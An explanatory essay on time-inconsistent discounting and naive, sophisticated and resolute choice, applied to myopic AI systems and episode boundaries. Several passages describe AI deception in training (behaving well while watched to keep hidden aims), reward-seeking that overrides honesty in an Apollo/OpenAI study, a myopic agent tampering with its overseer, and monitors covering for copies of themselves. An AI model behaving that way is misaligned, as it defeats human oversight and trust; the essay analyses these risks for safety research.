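# Naive and sophisticated choice under time-inconsistent preferences as a model of myopic AI

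## What are time-inconsistent preferences, and what do they have to do with myopic AI?

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when the plan that is best today stops being best later, even though the agent has learned nothing new. Economists have studied such preferences since the 1950s, mostly to explain why people save too little, put off unpleasant jobs and sometimes pay to have their own choices restricted. AI safety researchers came to the same models through their interest in myopic AI systems, which care only about the near future. Some hope to build such systems, and others expect ordinary training to produce them whether or not anyone wants them. A myopic system can look like a series of agents with shifting aims, which economists and philosophers call selves. A self is the agent at one time step, or during one stretch of activity, with the preferences it has then.

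### Discounting, and what Strotz added

Most formal accounts of choice over time begin with discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. The discount function d(t) is the weight an agent gives now to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. To value a plan, the agent multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results.

In the textbook version, every step of delay shrinks the weight by the same factor, so d(t) = γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 90 one step away and 81 two steps away. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this rule, called exponential discounting, in 1937. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that the rule was appealing because it made the mathematics tractable. Samuelson stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were. According to the literature that Skalse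 and Abate (2025) draw on in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, hyperbolic discounting fits experiments on people and other animals better. In hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, and the weights drop steeply over the first few steps and then level off.

Samuelson's rule describes how someone values a plan at one moment. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what happens to the plan later. He imagined a person with a fixed stock of goods who works out the best schedule for consuming it, follows the schedule for a while, and then chooses again. Even if everything has gone as the person expected, the second schedule will generally differ from the first. The schedules can differ when the weight given to a pleasure depends on how far away it is. Someone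 may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and that reason is as good in June as in August. But if the pleasure counts for more simply because it is close, its weight changes every day. Strotz showed that, with weights of this kind, the person will still choose the original schedule later only if discounting is exponential.

Strotz saw nothing irrational in a person who keeps revising plans this way, and drew a conclusion that shaped the later literature: "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals." Miller and Yampolskiy defend the same view using economists' definition of rationality, which requires only that an agent have complete, reflexive and transitive preferences and act on them. Each self can meet that standard while disagreeing with the others, just as two people who want different things can both be rational.

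### The gym

Skalse and Abate give an example in which an agent can buy a gym membership or go home. If it buys, it can then exercise or go home, and if it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later. Buying is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights are 1 for now, 1/2 for the next step and 1/3 for the step after that.

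At the start, the plan to buy the membership, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1. Going home is worth 0, so the plan is worth starting. Once the agent has bought the membership, the fee is in the past and the agent discounts from the new present. Exercising then counts in full and the benefits count for half, so continuing is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home.

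| Course of action | Worth at the start | Worth after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | no longer possible |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | +1 | −1 |

The agent's relative weighting of exercise and benefits has changed, even though it has learned nothing new about gyms. At the start, it weights a reward at the third step two-thirds as much as one at the second (1/3 against 1/2), so the 30 is worth 20 at the time of exercise, more than the 16 it gives up by exercising. Once it is in the gym, it weights the third step only half as much as the second, so the 30 is worth 15, which is less than 16. An exponential discounter would never pay for this plan and then skip the exercise, because it always weights each step γ times as much as the one before. It values the full plan at −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), which can exceed 0 only if −16 + 30γ is positive, and that is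 also the condition for exercising once it has paid.

Miller and Yampolskiy get the same reversal when the same two numbers are prizes, so it does not depend on the fee or on the exercise being unpleasant. An agent with the same weights must choose on Tuesday between 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10 and prefers to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15 and takes the 16.

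An agent with such preferences will act at the gym according to how it treats its own future choices, and the literature has three main accounts of how it does so.

At each step, a naive agent makes the best plan by its present preferences and wrongly assumes that it will carry the plan out. At the start it sees a plan worth +1, so it buys the membership. Once inside the gym, it plans again, prefers going home to exercising, and goes home. It has paid for a membership it didn't use, which was the worst available outcome by its initial preferences.

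A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what its later selves will choose and picks its best action given that prediction. Reasoning backwards, it sees that it would go home once inside the gym, so buying a membership would be worth −1, and it never buys one. It has the same preferences as the naive agent at every step and differs only in predicting its later choices correctly. This saves it the membership fee, but it still misses the outcome worth +1.

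A resolute agent carries out its original plan even when its present preferences favour departing from it. It buys and then exercises, even though exercising is worth −1 under its current weights and it is free not to.

Skalse and Abate turn these descriptions into conditions on a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might reach. A resolute policy maximises discounted reward with the weights counted from the first step, however far along the agent is. A naive policy takes, at each point, an action that some resolute policy would take if the agent were starting from there. A sophisticated policy takes only actions that are best given that the same policy will choose all the later ones. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, the standard case, the same policies meet all three conditions, and these are the ordinary optimal policies. They also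 prove that a resolute agent may have to act differently in the same situation depending on when it got there, whereas naive and sophisticated agents never need a rule that depends on more than the present situation.

Which of the three is best depends on who is judging. The self at the start ranks the resolute outcome first, the self in the gym would rather go home, and an outsider who added up the undiscounted numbers would get +13 for the full plan and agree with the self at the start.

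### Episodes and episodic myopia

In reinforcement learning, a training program lets a system act, scores the result with a number called the reward, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It usually assigns the reward at the end of an episode, a bounded stretch of activity such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Under strict episode myopia, the system's preferences depend only on reward in the current episode. Its discount function over episodes gives weight 1 to the current episode and 0 to all others.

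In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues that the word "episode" covers two different things. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers pick out, such as a chess game. The incentivized episode is the span over which training directly pushes a system to care about the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing that happens after 1 July can affect it, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long and may be much shorter. The two kinds of episode can differ in length. Suppose someone treats a language model's prediction of a single token (a word or piece of a word) as an episode. As Carlsmith understands the usual architecture, training also encourages the model to do work at one token that helps with later ones, so the incentivized episode extends beyond that single token.

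*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. By this definition, a single conversation can contain two episodes. If a model does a piece of work, and training then rewards it separately for confessing to any cheating in that work, the work and the confession belong to different episodes.

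However one draws the boundary, a strictly myopic system has selves with different aims. Monday's self values reward on Monday and Tuesday's self values it on Tuesday, much as an agent weighs the same workout differently at the gym door and inside. Whether these selves conflict or ignore one another depends on the exact form of the myopia.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post on an AI safety forum, distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only short-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the system itself has only short-term goals. Xu and Hubinger, who wrote the post, argue that such training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and they admit that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

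A model trained only on short-term results can still learn a long-term goal. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model could learn to want coins within those ten minutes, or to want coins over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during the ten minutes, they earn the same score, so developers can't use the scores to distinguish them. The model might even score better with the longer-term goal, if that goal is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins. Evolution is a partial precedent. It has been running for a few billion years, so it cannot have selected anyone for effects a trillion years out, yet some people care about the world on that timescale.

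*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives some evidence about how likely a system is to come to want the reward itself. The study took several versions of a model saved during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other set swapped the preferences. The study measured how far the model favoured the grader's preference by comparing how often the two copies used the style. The difference tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, but it stayed small when the documents contrasted two authorities other than the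 grader. On a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded.

So training on a score can strengthen a model's disposition to pursue that score, but the study does not establish over what time span the model pursues it. The study's definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes both a system that wants the grader's approval for its own sake, which could be strictly myopic, and one that seeks approval to protect some further aim, such as gaining influence later, which could not.

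### Why anyone would want a short-sighted AI

Myopia is attractive because it might prevent deception. Suppose a system in training has aims that its trainers would want to remove. If it foresees this, it may behave exactly as they wish while they are watching, so that training leaves its aims alone, and act on those aims afterwards. Xu and Hubinger describe this kind of deception as sacrificing reward now for reward later. An agent that never makes that trade seems to have no reason to deceive its trainers, no matter how clever it is or how bad its aims are.

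They illustrate this with a button that gives the agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that gives the next episode weight w values pressing at 1 − 10w, so it presses only if w is below one tenth. The strictly myopic agent has w = 0 and always presses. Restraint is the warning sign here, unlike in a child who gives up one marshmallow now for two later, because an agent that can hold back from the button can also hold back from revealing its aims. When the later stakes are large, very little foresight seems to be needed to undo the argument. If the later penalty is −1,000 instead of −10, a weight just over one thousandth is enough to stop the agent from pressing.

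Short-sightedness would have other uses. Xu and Hubinger consider an agent that tries to imitate a human and cares only about the present step. It would never imitate badly now to make its job easier later, for instance by handing the human a simple plan whose execution is easy to copy. Redwood Research expects that developers could probably catch a system that wants only reward on the current episode. They could truthfully offer it full control over its own reward inside a sealed environment. A system that accepted would reveal itself and might never be deployed, so a schemer with long-term plans would decline. A strictly myopic system has no plans beyond the episode to protect, so it should accept if it believes the offer, which is far from certain. It would also make a better monitor for copies of itself, since it gains nothing in its own episode by covering up for them.

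This is a case for removing one motive, and Xu and Hubinger are clear that myopia does not make a system safe in general. A myopic agent that wants its overseer's approval has a reason to tamper with the overseer's brain if it can do so within the episode. A myopic agent could also have the peculiar goal of not pressing the button, and would then behave just like a far-sighted one. In fact, any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. Xu and Hubinger doubt that training would often produce goals like that, but because they are possible, we learn little from knowing that a system is myopic until we also know its goal.

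### Partial agency, and two theories of choice

In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski (2019) treats myopia as one kind of partial agency. An agent's choices affect what it cares about through various channels. A full agent optimises through all of them, while a partial agent optimises through only some. A myopic agent does not optimise through its influence on later rounds. A good forecaster is partial because it reduces its errors by changing its beliefs to fit the world, but not by changing the world to fit its beliefs. A machine that lets people switch it off when it could have stopped them is also partial. Demski regards the distinction as crude and probably confused, and grants that it might be odd to call a myopic agent partial at all, since a short horizon is only a preference about time. The terms are still useful because much of the argument over myopia is about whether an agent that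 ignores a channel will keep ignoring it.

Agents can differ in the channels they count because they follow different decision theories, which are accounts of how to choose rationally. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what the agent should expect to be true given that it performs the act, whether or not the act is the cause. The two theories usually agree, but they disagree when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to produce, so Demski places the causal theory nearer to partial agency and the evidential theory nearer to full agency.

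Imagine a long row of selves, one per episode, all strictly myopic and all reasoning alike. Each can press the button, which adds 1 to its own episode and subtracts 10 from the next. If the previous self pressed, the present self loses 10 whatever it does now. A causal reasoner sees that pressing adds 1 in either case, so it presses. For an evidential reasoner, pressing is strong evidence that the previous self, which thinks the same way, pressed too. It expects a total of −9 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't press. It acts as if it cared about later episodes, even though it cares only about its own. Xu and Hubinger count this among the main gaps in the safety case.

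Xu and Hubinger also expect causal reasoners to rewrite themselves into agents that reason differently, because causal reasoners do worse than some rivals on many decision problems. Redwood Research worries more generally that short-sighted goals may not survive reflection. An agent that wants only current reward has little reason to give its successors the same goal, and if it also cares slightly about the longer term, only that weaker interest gives it a reason to influence what comes next. Demski long assumed that all kinds of agents are under immense pressure to become full agents, but began to doubt this, partly because learning seems to produce partial agents by default. A self that gives later episodes no weight also has no obvious motive to spend effort shaping its successors.

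The gym-goer can at most leave a deposit with a friend to help them stick to their plan, but a capable AI might be able to examine its own preferences and change them, for its present and future selves. Would a short-sighted agent with that ability and time to reflect stay short-sighted?

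## Which kinds of short-sightedness set an agent against its later selves?

An agent's selves conflict when they disagree about how much the remaining dates matter relative to one another. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) turned this idea into an exact test in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. Caring little about the future does not by itself cause such conflict. An agent can give next week almost no weight and still agree with next week's self about everything that self will have to decide. An agent that looks decades ahead may still change its plans every day.

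### The proportionality test

Samuelson's model gives every self the same discount function and restarts it at each step, while Lattimore and Hutter let each self have its own. People's discounting seems to change with age, since children plan a few months ahead and adults think about retirement. A designer might also want a learning system to look further ahead as it ages, so that it keeps exploring.

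Write w_k(t) for the weight that the self at step k gives to a reward at date t. The agent's preferences are time-consistent if, in every possible environment, all its selves have the same set of best plans. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this happens exactly when, for each step k, there is a positive number a_k such that

w_k(t) = a_k · w_1(t) for every date t from k onwards.

In words, each self's weights on the remaining dates must be proportional to the first self's weights on those dates. Weights on past dates don't matter, because no choice can change a past reward.

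One half of the proof is short. If a later self's weights are all three times the first self's, the later self values every plan three times as highly, so it ranks them in the same order.

The other half involves a choice between a reward of r at one date and a reward of 1 at a later date. An agent prefers to wait when the weight of the later date, divided by the weight of the earlier one, is greater than r. If two selves have different ratios for the same pair of dates, they will disagree for any r between those ratios. In the gym example, the ratios are 2/3 and 1/2, and r is the cost of exercise divided by its benefits, 16/30 or about 0.53, which lies between them. Both selves would favour exercising if the benefits were worth 40, and neither would if they were worth 20. They disagree only when the benefits are between 24 and 32. Inconsistent preferences therefore guarantee a conflict in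 some situations, but an agent may never face one of them.

Ratios need weights above zero, so Lattimore and Hutter deal with zeros first. Suppose the first self gives some date no weight, a later self gives it a positive weight, and the agent can choose between 0 and 1 at that date. The later self's only best plan is to take the 1. The first self is indifferent, so it counts both plans as best. The two sets of best plans differ, so the agent fails the test even though no two selves want opposite things. Strict episode myopia fails the test in this way.

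In *Time Consistent Discounting*, an earlier version of the paper, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) derived the same condition using ties. They pick two rewards, at different times, that the first self values equally. A consistent later self must also value them equally, which fixes the ratio of the weights it gives to those two times.

### Why only exponential discounting survives a restart

Most discount rules in economics depend only on delay. Every self uses the same function d, counting from its own present, so a date that is n + 1 steps away for the first self is n steps away for the second. The test then requires a single constant a such that d(n) = a · d(n + 1) for every n. Since d(0) = 1, it follows that d(1) = 1/a, d(2) = 1/a², and in general d(n) = γ^n with γ = 1/a, which is exponential discounting.

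Strotz had proved this for continuous time and named it the harmony case. He gives the example of a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. If the two years have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, the person faces the same decision again and confirms the plan. Strotz also saw that the later weights must be a positive multiple of the earlier ones, but he applied this condition only to rules that restart at every moment.

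Many more discount rules are consistent if the agent does not restart its weights from each new present. Suppose an agent permanently assigns the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on to the successive dates of its life. At step 1 it cares four times as much about the present as about the next step. At step 100 it cares almost equally about the two. It becomes more far-sighted as it ages, yet its selves never disagree, because they all use the same weight for each date. If each self restarted the same sequence from its own present, the agent's preferences would be inconsistent over time. Skalse and Abate describe exponential discounting as the only consistent kind, which is true of rules that depend only on delay. Lattimore and Hutter show that any pattern of weights is consistent if the weights are fixed to dates, and that every consistent rule has this form, apart from differences in the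 scale of each self's weights.

### Six rules compared

The table shows the results of the test for an agent's first two selves under six rules. In the last row, each date stands for a whole episode.

| Rule | First self's weights on dates 1, 2, 3, 4 | Second self's weights on dates 2, 3, 4 | Passes? | How the two selves differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | Yes | They agree |
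| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | No | They disagree about every pair of dates |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 | 1, 0.45, 0.405 | No | They disagree about date 2 against any later date |
| Sliding horizon, H = 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | No | They disagree about date 2 against date 3 |
| Fixed end date, after date 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | They agree |
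| Strict episode myopia | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | No | The first is indifferent to date 2 and everything after it |

Exponential discounting is time-consistent for any discount factor γ above zero, however small. As one justification for it, Lattimore and Hutter mention that an agent would discount future rewards this way if it expected to die with probability 1 − γ at each step and cared about nothing after its death.

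Hyperbolic discounting sets an agent against its later selves because the agent gives two distant dates nearly equal weight, but favours the earlier one more strongly as both approach. With k = 1 per week, the ratio of each week's weight to the previous week's starts at 1/2, then rises to 2/3, 3/4 and on towards 1. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people would choose $50 in three years and three weeks over $20 in three years, but $20 now over $50 in three weeks. A hyperbolic discounter with this k does the same. It values $50 in three weeks at $12.50, less than $20 now, but from three years away it values the $50 at about 31 cents and the $20 at about 13 cents.

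Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also known as beta-delta discounting, is a simpler rule with a similar effect. A reward now has weight 1, and a reward n steps away has weight β · δ^n. The factor δ works like γ in exponential discounting, while β reduces the weight of every later reward by the same proportion. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied the rule to individual choice and argued that such preferences give people a motive to constrain their own future choices. A typical symptom, given by Montiel Olea and Strzalecki, is that a person prefers 1 now to 2 in the next period, but prefers 2 in two periods to 1 in the next. With the weights in the table, 2 in the next period is worth 0.9, which is less than 1 now. When both rewards are moved one period later, the 2 is worth 0.81 and the 1 is worth 0.45.

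Under this rule, the first and second selves disagree only about how much the second self should favour its own date over later ones. They agree about the relative weights of all dates beyond the second, for example that date 4 deserves 0.9 times the weight of date 3. Each self gives extra weight to its own present but doesn't want later selves to do the same. If β is 1, no self gives its present this extra weight, and the rule becomes exponential discounting.

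All these failures favour the present, but an agent can also conflict with its later selves by favouring the future. Strotz noted that if weights rose with distance in time, the agent would be a miser, always saving for a treat that it kept putting off.

### Sliding horizons and fixed end dates

An agent with a sliding horizon of H = 2 cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. Suppose its second self can choose between a reward of 5 at date 2 and a reward of 6 at date 3. The first self wants it to take the 5, because date 3 lies beyond the first self's horizon. The second self cares equally about both dates, so it waits for the 6. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, such an agent puts off collecting a growing reward forever. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also have sliding horizons, but Lattimore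 and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in them because most games don't reward delay in this way.

These conflicts arise only between selves whose horizons overlap. The first self cares what the second does because it cares about date 2. It doesn't care what the third does, because the third self's choices affect only dates that the first ignores. If the horizon H is one step, no two horizons overlap, and no self cares what any other does. Lengthening the horizon to two steps therefore creates a conflict.

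An agent with a fixed end date may be just as short-sighted, but it is consistent. All its selves count rewards up to the same date, so its horizon shrinks by one step with every step it takes. Selves after that date care about no rewards, so they have nothing to disagree about. One practical drawback, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, is that somebody must know the agent's lifetime in advance.

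People easily confuse the two kinds of horizon in conversation. Krueger's *Let's Talk About Convergent Rationality* discusses the thesis that AI systems must become more rational. In the comments, Krueger asked the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah about an AI with a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second, or of zero. Shah replied that an AI with the tiny horizon would still seem rational and competent, but with strange preferences. Krueger answered that many people would find time-inconsistent preferences irrational. Shah didn't see the problem, since a person might reasonably want ice cream within the next half hour and care little about it afterwards, and one could treat the current time as part of the agent's situation. Krueger objected that an agent never has direct access to the time and can only infer it from what it has observed. Krueger also recalled that finite-horizon versions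 of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, have inconsistent preferences even though they take their whole history into account.

Shah then realised that they had been describing different agents. Krueger meant one that always cares about the next five seconds, so that two seconds after the start it cares about what happens up to the seventh second. Shah had been thinking of an agent whose five-second period is fixed at the start, so that after two seconds it cares about the remaining three. Shah agreed that Krueger's agent had time-inconsistent preferences and seemed less rational.

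Shah had also misunderstood the horizon of zero, taking it to mean an agent that does nothing, like a rock. Krueger meant a system that pursues only its immediate reward, which Shah was willing to call rational and goal-directed too. Of the three agents, only the one with overlapping horizons struck Shah as less than rational.

### How far from consistent?

An agent can fail the test by a little or a lot. Lattimore and Hutter measure the damage as regret, which is the value of the first self's best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does when each self follows its own best plan. Both values use the first self's weights. They prove that this regret is at most the sum of the differences between successive selves' weights on the dates ahead of them, up to the point where the first self has nothing left to gain or lose.

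An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 might look only 50 steps ahead, perhaps because its computer is slow. This agent is inconsistent because each new self sees one date further ahead, but the newly visible dates have very small weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most about 0.05, out of a possible total of nearly 10. Rounding errors in the weights are harmless for the same reason.

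With a sliding horizon and no discounting, the bound does not rule out a total loss for the first self. Each new self adds a date at full weight, so over H steps the differences add up to H, which is the most the first self could have gained. An agent whose concern for the future stops abruptly is far more dangerous than one whose concern fades gradually, even when both look equally far ahead.

### Indifference and disagreement

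Strict episode myopia has the most abrupt cutoff, but the cutoff does not harm the earlier self. The agent's preferences are consistent within an episode, because every step counts rewards up to the same end date. When the next episode begins, the cutoff moves later. If each day is an episode, Monday's self gives Tuesday's rewards a weight of zero, while Tuesday's self gives them a weight of one. The agent therefore fails the consistency test, because no multiple of zero is one.

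Two selves can conflict over a choice only if both care about its outcome. A strictly myopic agent values only the current day's reward, so its Monday self places zero value on all of Tuesday's options, whether Tuesday's self earns 5, earns 50, or gives up the day's reward for Wednesday's sake. If asked for a Tuesday plan, Monday's self might name any plan, and Tuesday's self would probably drop it, but Monday's self would lose nothing. By contrast, a person who buys a gym membership strictly prefers that their later self exercise, and loses by their own standards when that self goes home. On Lattimore and Hutter's measure, a strictly myopic agent's first self has no regret, whatever its later selves do, because its own choices have already secured everything it values.

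Monday's self can still do Tuesday's self a great deal of harm. In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, Monday's self presses the button, gains 1 and leaves Tuesday's self 10 worse off. Tuesday's self would have preferred otherwise but can't undo the choice. The consistency test doesn't detect this harm because it covers only choices that are still open. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.01 is perfectly consistent, since its selves agree about every decision still to come, but it also presses the button.

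The indifference depends on the weights being exactly zero. Suppose Monday's self gives every later day a weight of 0.01, and each later self does the same from its own day. This is in effect quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.01 and δ = 1. Tuesday's self can take a reward of 1 or leave a reward of 10 for Wednesday. Monday's self values these options at 0.01 and 0.1, so it wants Tuesday's self to wait. Tuesday's self values them at 1 and 0.1, so it takes the 1. The two selves now disagree, though Monday's self would gain only 0.09 from getting its way.

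The conflict disappears if Monday's self instead gives Tuesday a weight of 0.01 and Wednesday a weight of 0.0001, as an exponential discounter would. It then values the 1 on Tuesday at 0.01 and the 10 on Wednesday at 0.001, so it agrees that Tuesday's self should take the 1. This agent and the previous one are both almost strictly myopic, and an observer could hardly tell them apart by how they treat the present. Whether a nearly myopic agent conflicts with its later selves depends on how it divides its small remaining concern among future days.

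### A discount factor of zero

Skalse and Abate's Proposition 1 is wrong at this same point. It states that a discount function is consistent if and only if it is proportional to γ^t for some γ in [0, 1]. If γ = 0, the weights are 1, 0, 0 and so on, which is strict myopia with one-step episodes.

But this function is inconsistent by Skalse and Abate's own definition. It requires that an agent that strictly prefers one stream of rewards to another still strictly prefers it when both streams start n steps later, for every n. An agent with γ = 0 strictly prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 0 now, but is indifferent between them when both are delayed by one step. The proposition should therefore exclude γ = 0, as Skalse and Abate do elsewhere in the paper when they introduce exponential discounting.

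The printed proposition would be correct under a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that the agent never strictly prefer the opposite stream after the delay. That definition allows indifference, so only the exponential rules and γ = 0 would pass. Whether strict myopia counts as time-inconsistent therefore depends on the definition. The stricter one is suitable for asking whether all the selves share the same aims, while the weaker one is more informative about whether any self would object to what a later one does.

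### Demski's definition of myopia

In a sequel to *Partial Agency*, written later in 2019, Demski used much the same mathematics to define myopia. The definition uses a table with a row for each decision and a column for each reward, where the entry f_n(i) is how much reward i counts in decision n. Demski proposes calling such an objective myopic if f_n(i) cannot be written as a function of i alone.

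Demski evidently means the definition to allow something like rescaling each row, because the post treats exponential discounting as non-myopic. Read literally, the definition would make exponential discounting myopic, since γ^(i − n) contains n. But multiplying row n by γ^n doesn't change what that decision favours, and it turns every entry into γ^i, which doesn't contain n. With this allowance for scale, an objective is myopic in Demski's sense when it fails Lattimore and Hutter's test.

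This sense of "myopic" is quite different from the everyday one. A hyperbolic discounter that gives real weight to the next century is myopic, while an exponential discounter with γ = 0.01 is not, and neither is an agent that cares about nothing after a fixed moment five seconds from now. Demski uses a separate term, "absolute myopia", for an agent that chooses each output only to maximise the very next reward. Its table has ones along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Absolute myopia is therefore a special case of the general definition, and an unusual one, because its selves are indifferent to one another, whereas in most other cases they disagree.

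Safety researchers are drawn to the special case of absolute myopia. Hubinger replied to Demski that, for safety, an agent would need to be closer to absolutely myopic than merely time-inconsistent, and that even absolute myopia would not rule out deception. An agent that cares about its own experience, for example, might gather resources to run simulations of itself. Hubinger wanted an agent whose objective concerned only its output, not the output's consequences.

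Demski also distinguished myopia from episodes, after conflating them in the earlier post. When nothing carries over from one episode to the next, an agent gains nothing from plans that span several episodes, whatever it cares about. Myopia makes a difference when present choices affect later rewards. A system that predicts a long sequence one item at a time could make a poor prediction now to make later items easier to predict, but an absolutely myopic predictor would not. It might still choose a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because the system made it, since that raises its score on the current item. The table of weights cannot rule this out, and Demski considered every definition so far, including this one, too hasty.

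Demski also gives an example in which the weights pass the test and the selves still disagree. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. A smaller sum lies in an open box beside it. By the time the agent chooses, the closed box is already full or empty, so an agent that considers only what its act will cause takes both. If the agent will face the problem repeatedly, it has some reason to build a reputation for taking one box. But if the occasions are far enough apart, any discounting makes that reputation worth less than the smaller sum. The agent then wants to take both boxes each time but wants its later selves to take only one, and Demski expects that it would gladly bind them if it could. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not cover this case, because the environments in their model respond only to what an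 agent has done, not to predictions of what it will do.

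## What does a naive agent do, and what does its naivety cost?

At each step, a naive agent works out the best plan by its present preferences and takes the plan's first action. It then discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from wherever that action has brought it. Lattimore and Hutter call the resulting behaviour a mixed policy, because each action comes from a different self's best plan.

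Replanning is harmless when the agent's current and later selves agree. A naive agent loses out when it takes an action that is worthwhile only if the plan is completed, and a later self drops the plan. For example, someone might buy a gym membership and then not go.

A program can follow this routine without having any beliefs about itself. Suppose a chess program searches ten moves ahead, plays the first move of the best line it finds, and searches again on its next turn. It rates the first move as if it were going to play its later moves in that line too. On the next turn, its search reaches a little further into the game, and it may choose a different move.

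### Waiting for ever

In Lattimore and Hutter's example of endless delay, an agent can stop or wait at each step. Waiting gives no reward, and stopping at step t gives a one-time reward of t/(t + 1), which is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, then 3/4, and keeps rising towards 1.

An agent with a sliding horizon of two steps compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 2 it could collect the 2/3, but its horizon now includes the 3/4 available at step 3, so it waits again. Because the next reward is always larger than the present one, the agent never stops and earns nothing. Waiting would be correct by each self's preferences if the next self stopped, but the next self always waits too.

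A longer horizon doesn't help. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent always plans to stop 99 steps later, so it never stops. With a horizon of one step, it sees nothing better than the available 1/2 and takes it at once, so it gets more than the agent with the longer horizon. An agent with a fixed end date also does well, since it waits until that date and then collects its reward.

An exponential discounter always stops too. With γ = 0.9, stopping at steps 1 to 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583 from the start, so the agent plans to stop at step 3. It still prefers to stop when it gets there, and it collects 3/4. In general, it prefers stopping at step t to waiting one more step when γ is at most 1 − 1/(t + 1)². This bound rises towards 1 as t grows, so any γ below 1 eventually satisfies the condition. An agent with γ = 0.98 waits until step 7 and collects 7/8.

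### When small disagreements add up

The agent with the two-step horizon loses everything its first self could have had. Lattimore and Hutter's bound on regret, which adds up the differences between successive selves' weights, allows for a loss this large. They also prove the bound is tight, meaning the loss comes very close to it in some environments.

Their proof uses an agent that cares equally about every future date up to a final one, but not at all about the present. At each date it can start a steady income or wait, and each wait makes the income very slightly larger. Waiting forfeits only the present payment, which the present self doesn't value, so every self waits until almost no dates remain. With about a hundred dates, the agent collects roughly one payment when it could have had nearly a hundred. Yet any two neighbouring selves disagree about how much only one date matters. When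 there are many selves, near-agreement between each self and the next is therefore not enough to prevent a large loss.

Lattimore and Hutter guess that game-playing programs seldom fail in this way because few games reward delay. If so, their success gives little reason to expect the same in other kinds of work. In chess, an opponent usually punishes a player who keeps putting things off. An agent writing a report or tuning a design may have no opponent, and one more round of preparation may always seem likely to improve the result slightly.

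### Procrastination

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies the same failure in people. It uses quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1, so every later date has the same weight, β.

In their main example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, which means missing that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing rises from 3 to 5, 8 and finally 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses. With β = 1/2, a naive person reasons as follows.

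| Saturday | Cost of writing today | Next Saturday's cost, at half weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 | Wait |
| Second | 5 | 4 | Wait |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 | Wait |
| Fourth | 13 | no later date | Write |

Three weeks in a row, the person plans to write the report the following week, and ends up missing the best film, a loss of 13. The first self would have preferred an immediate loss of 3, because even at half weight the later loss counts as 6.5. The later selves would also have preferred to find the report already finished.

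A much weaker bias can cause just as large a loss if the agent can delay enough times. Suppose β = 0.9 and the cost of a task grows by 10% per step. The agent weighs a cost of 1 now against 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 at the next step, so waiting seems to reduce the cost by 1%. It faces the same comparison at every step, and after 49 delays the cost is more than a hundred times what it was at the start. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that if no cost or reward can exceed some limit X, a naive agent can still lose almost 2X, however close β is to 1. This can happen when a task starts with a reward of X and almost no cost. The agent delays until the cost has risen to X, then keeps delaying while the reward shrinks to nothing.

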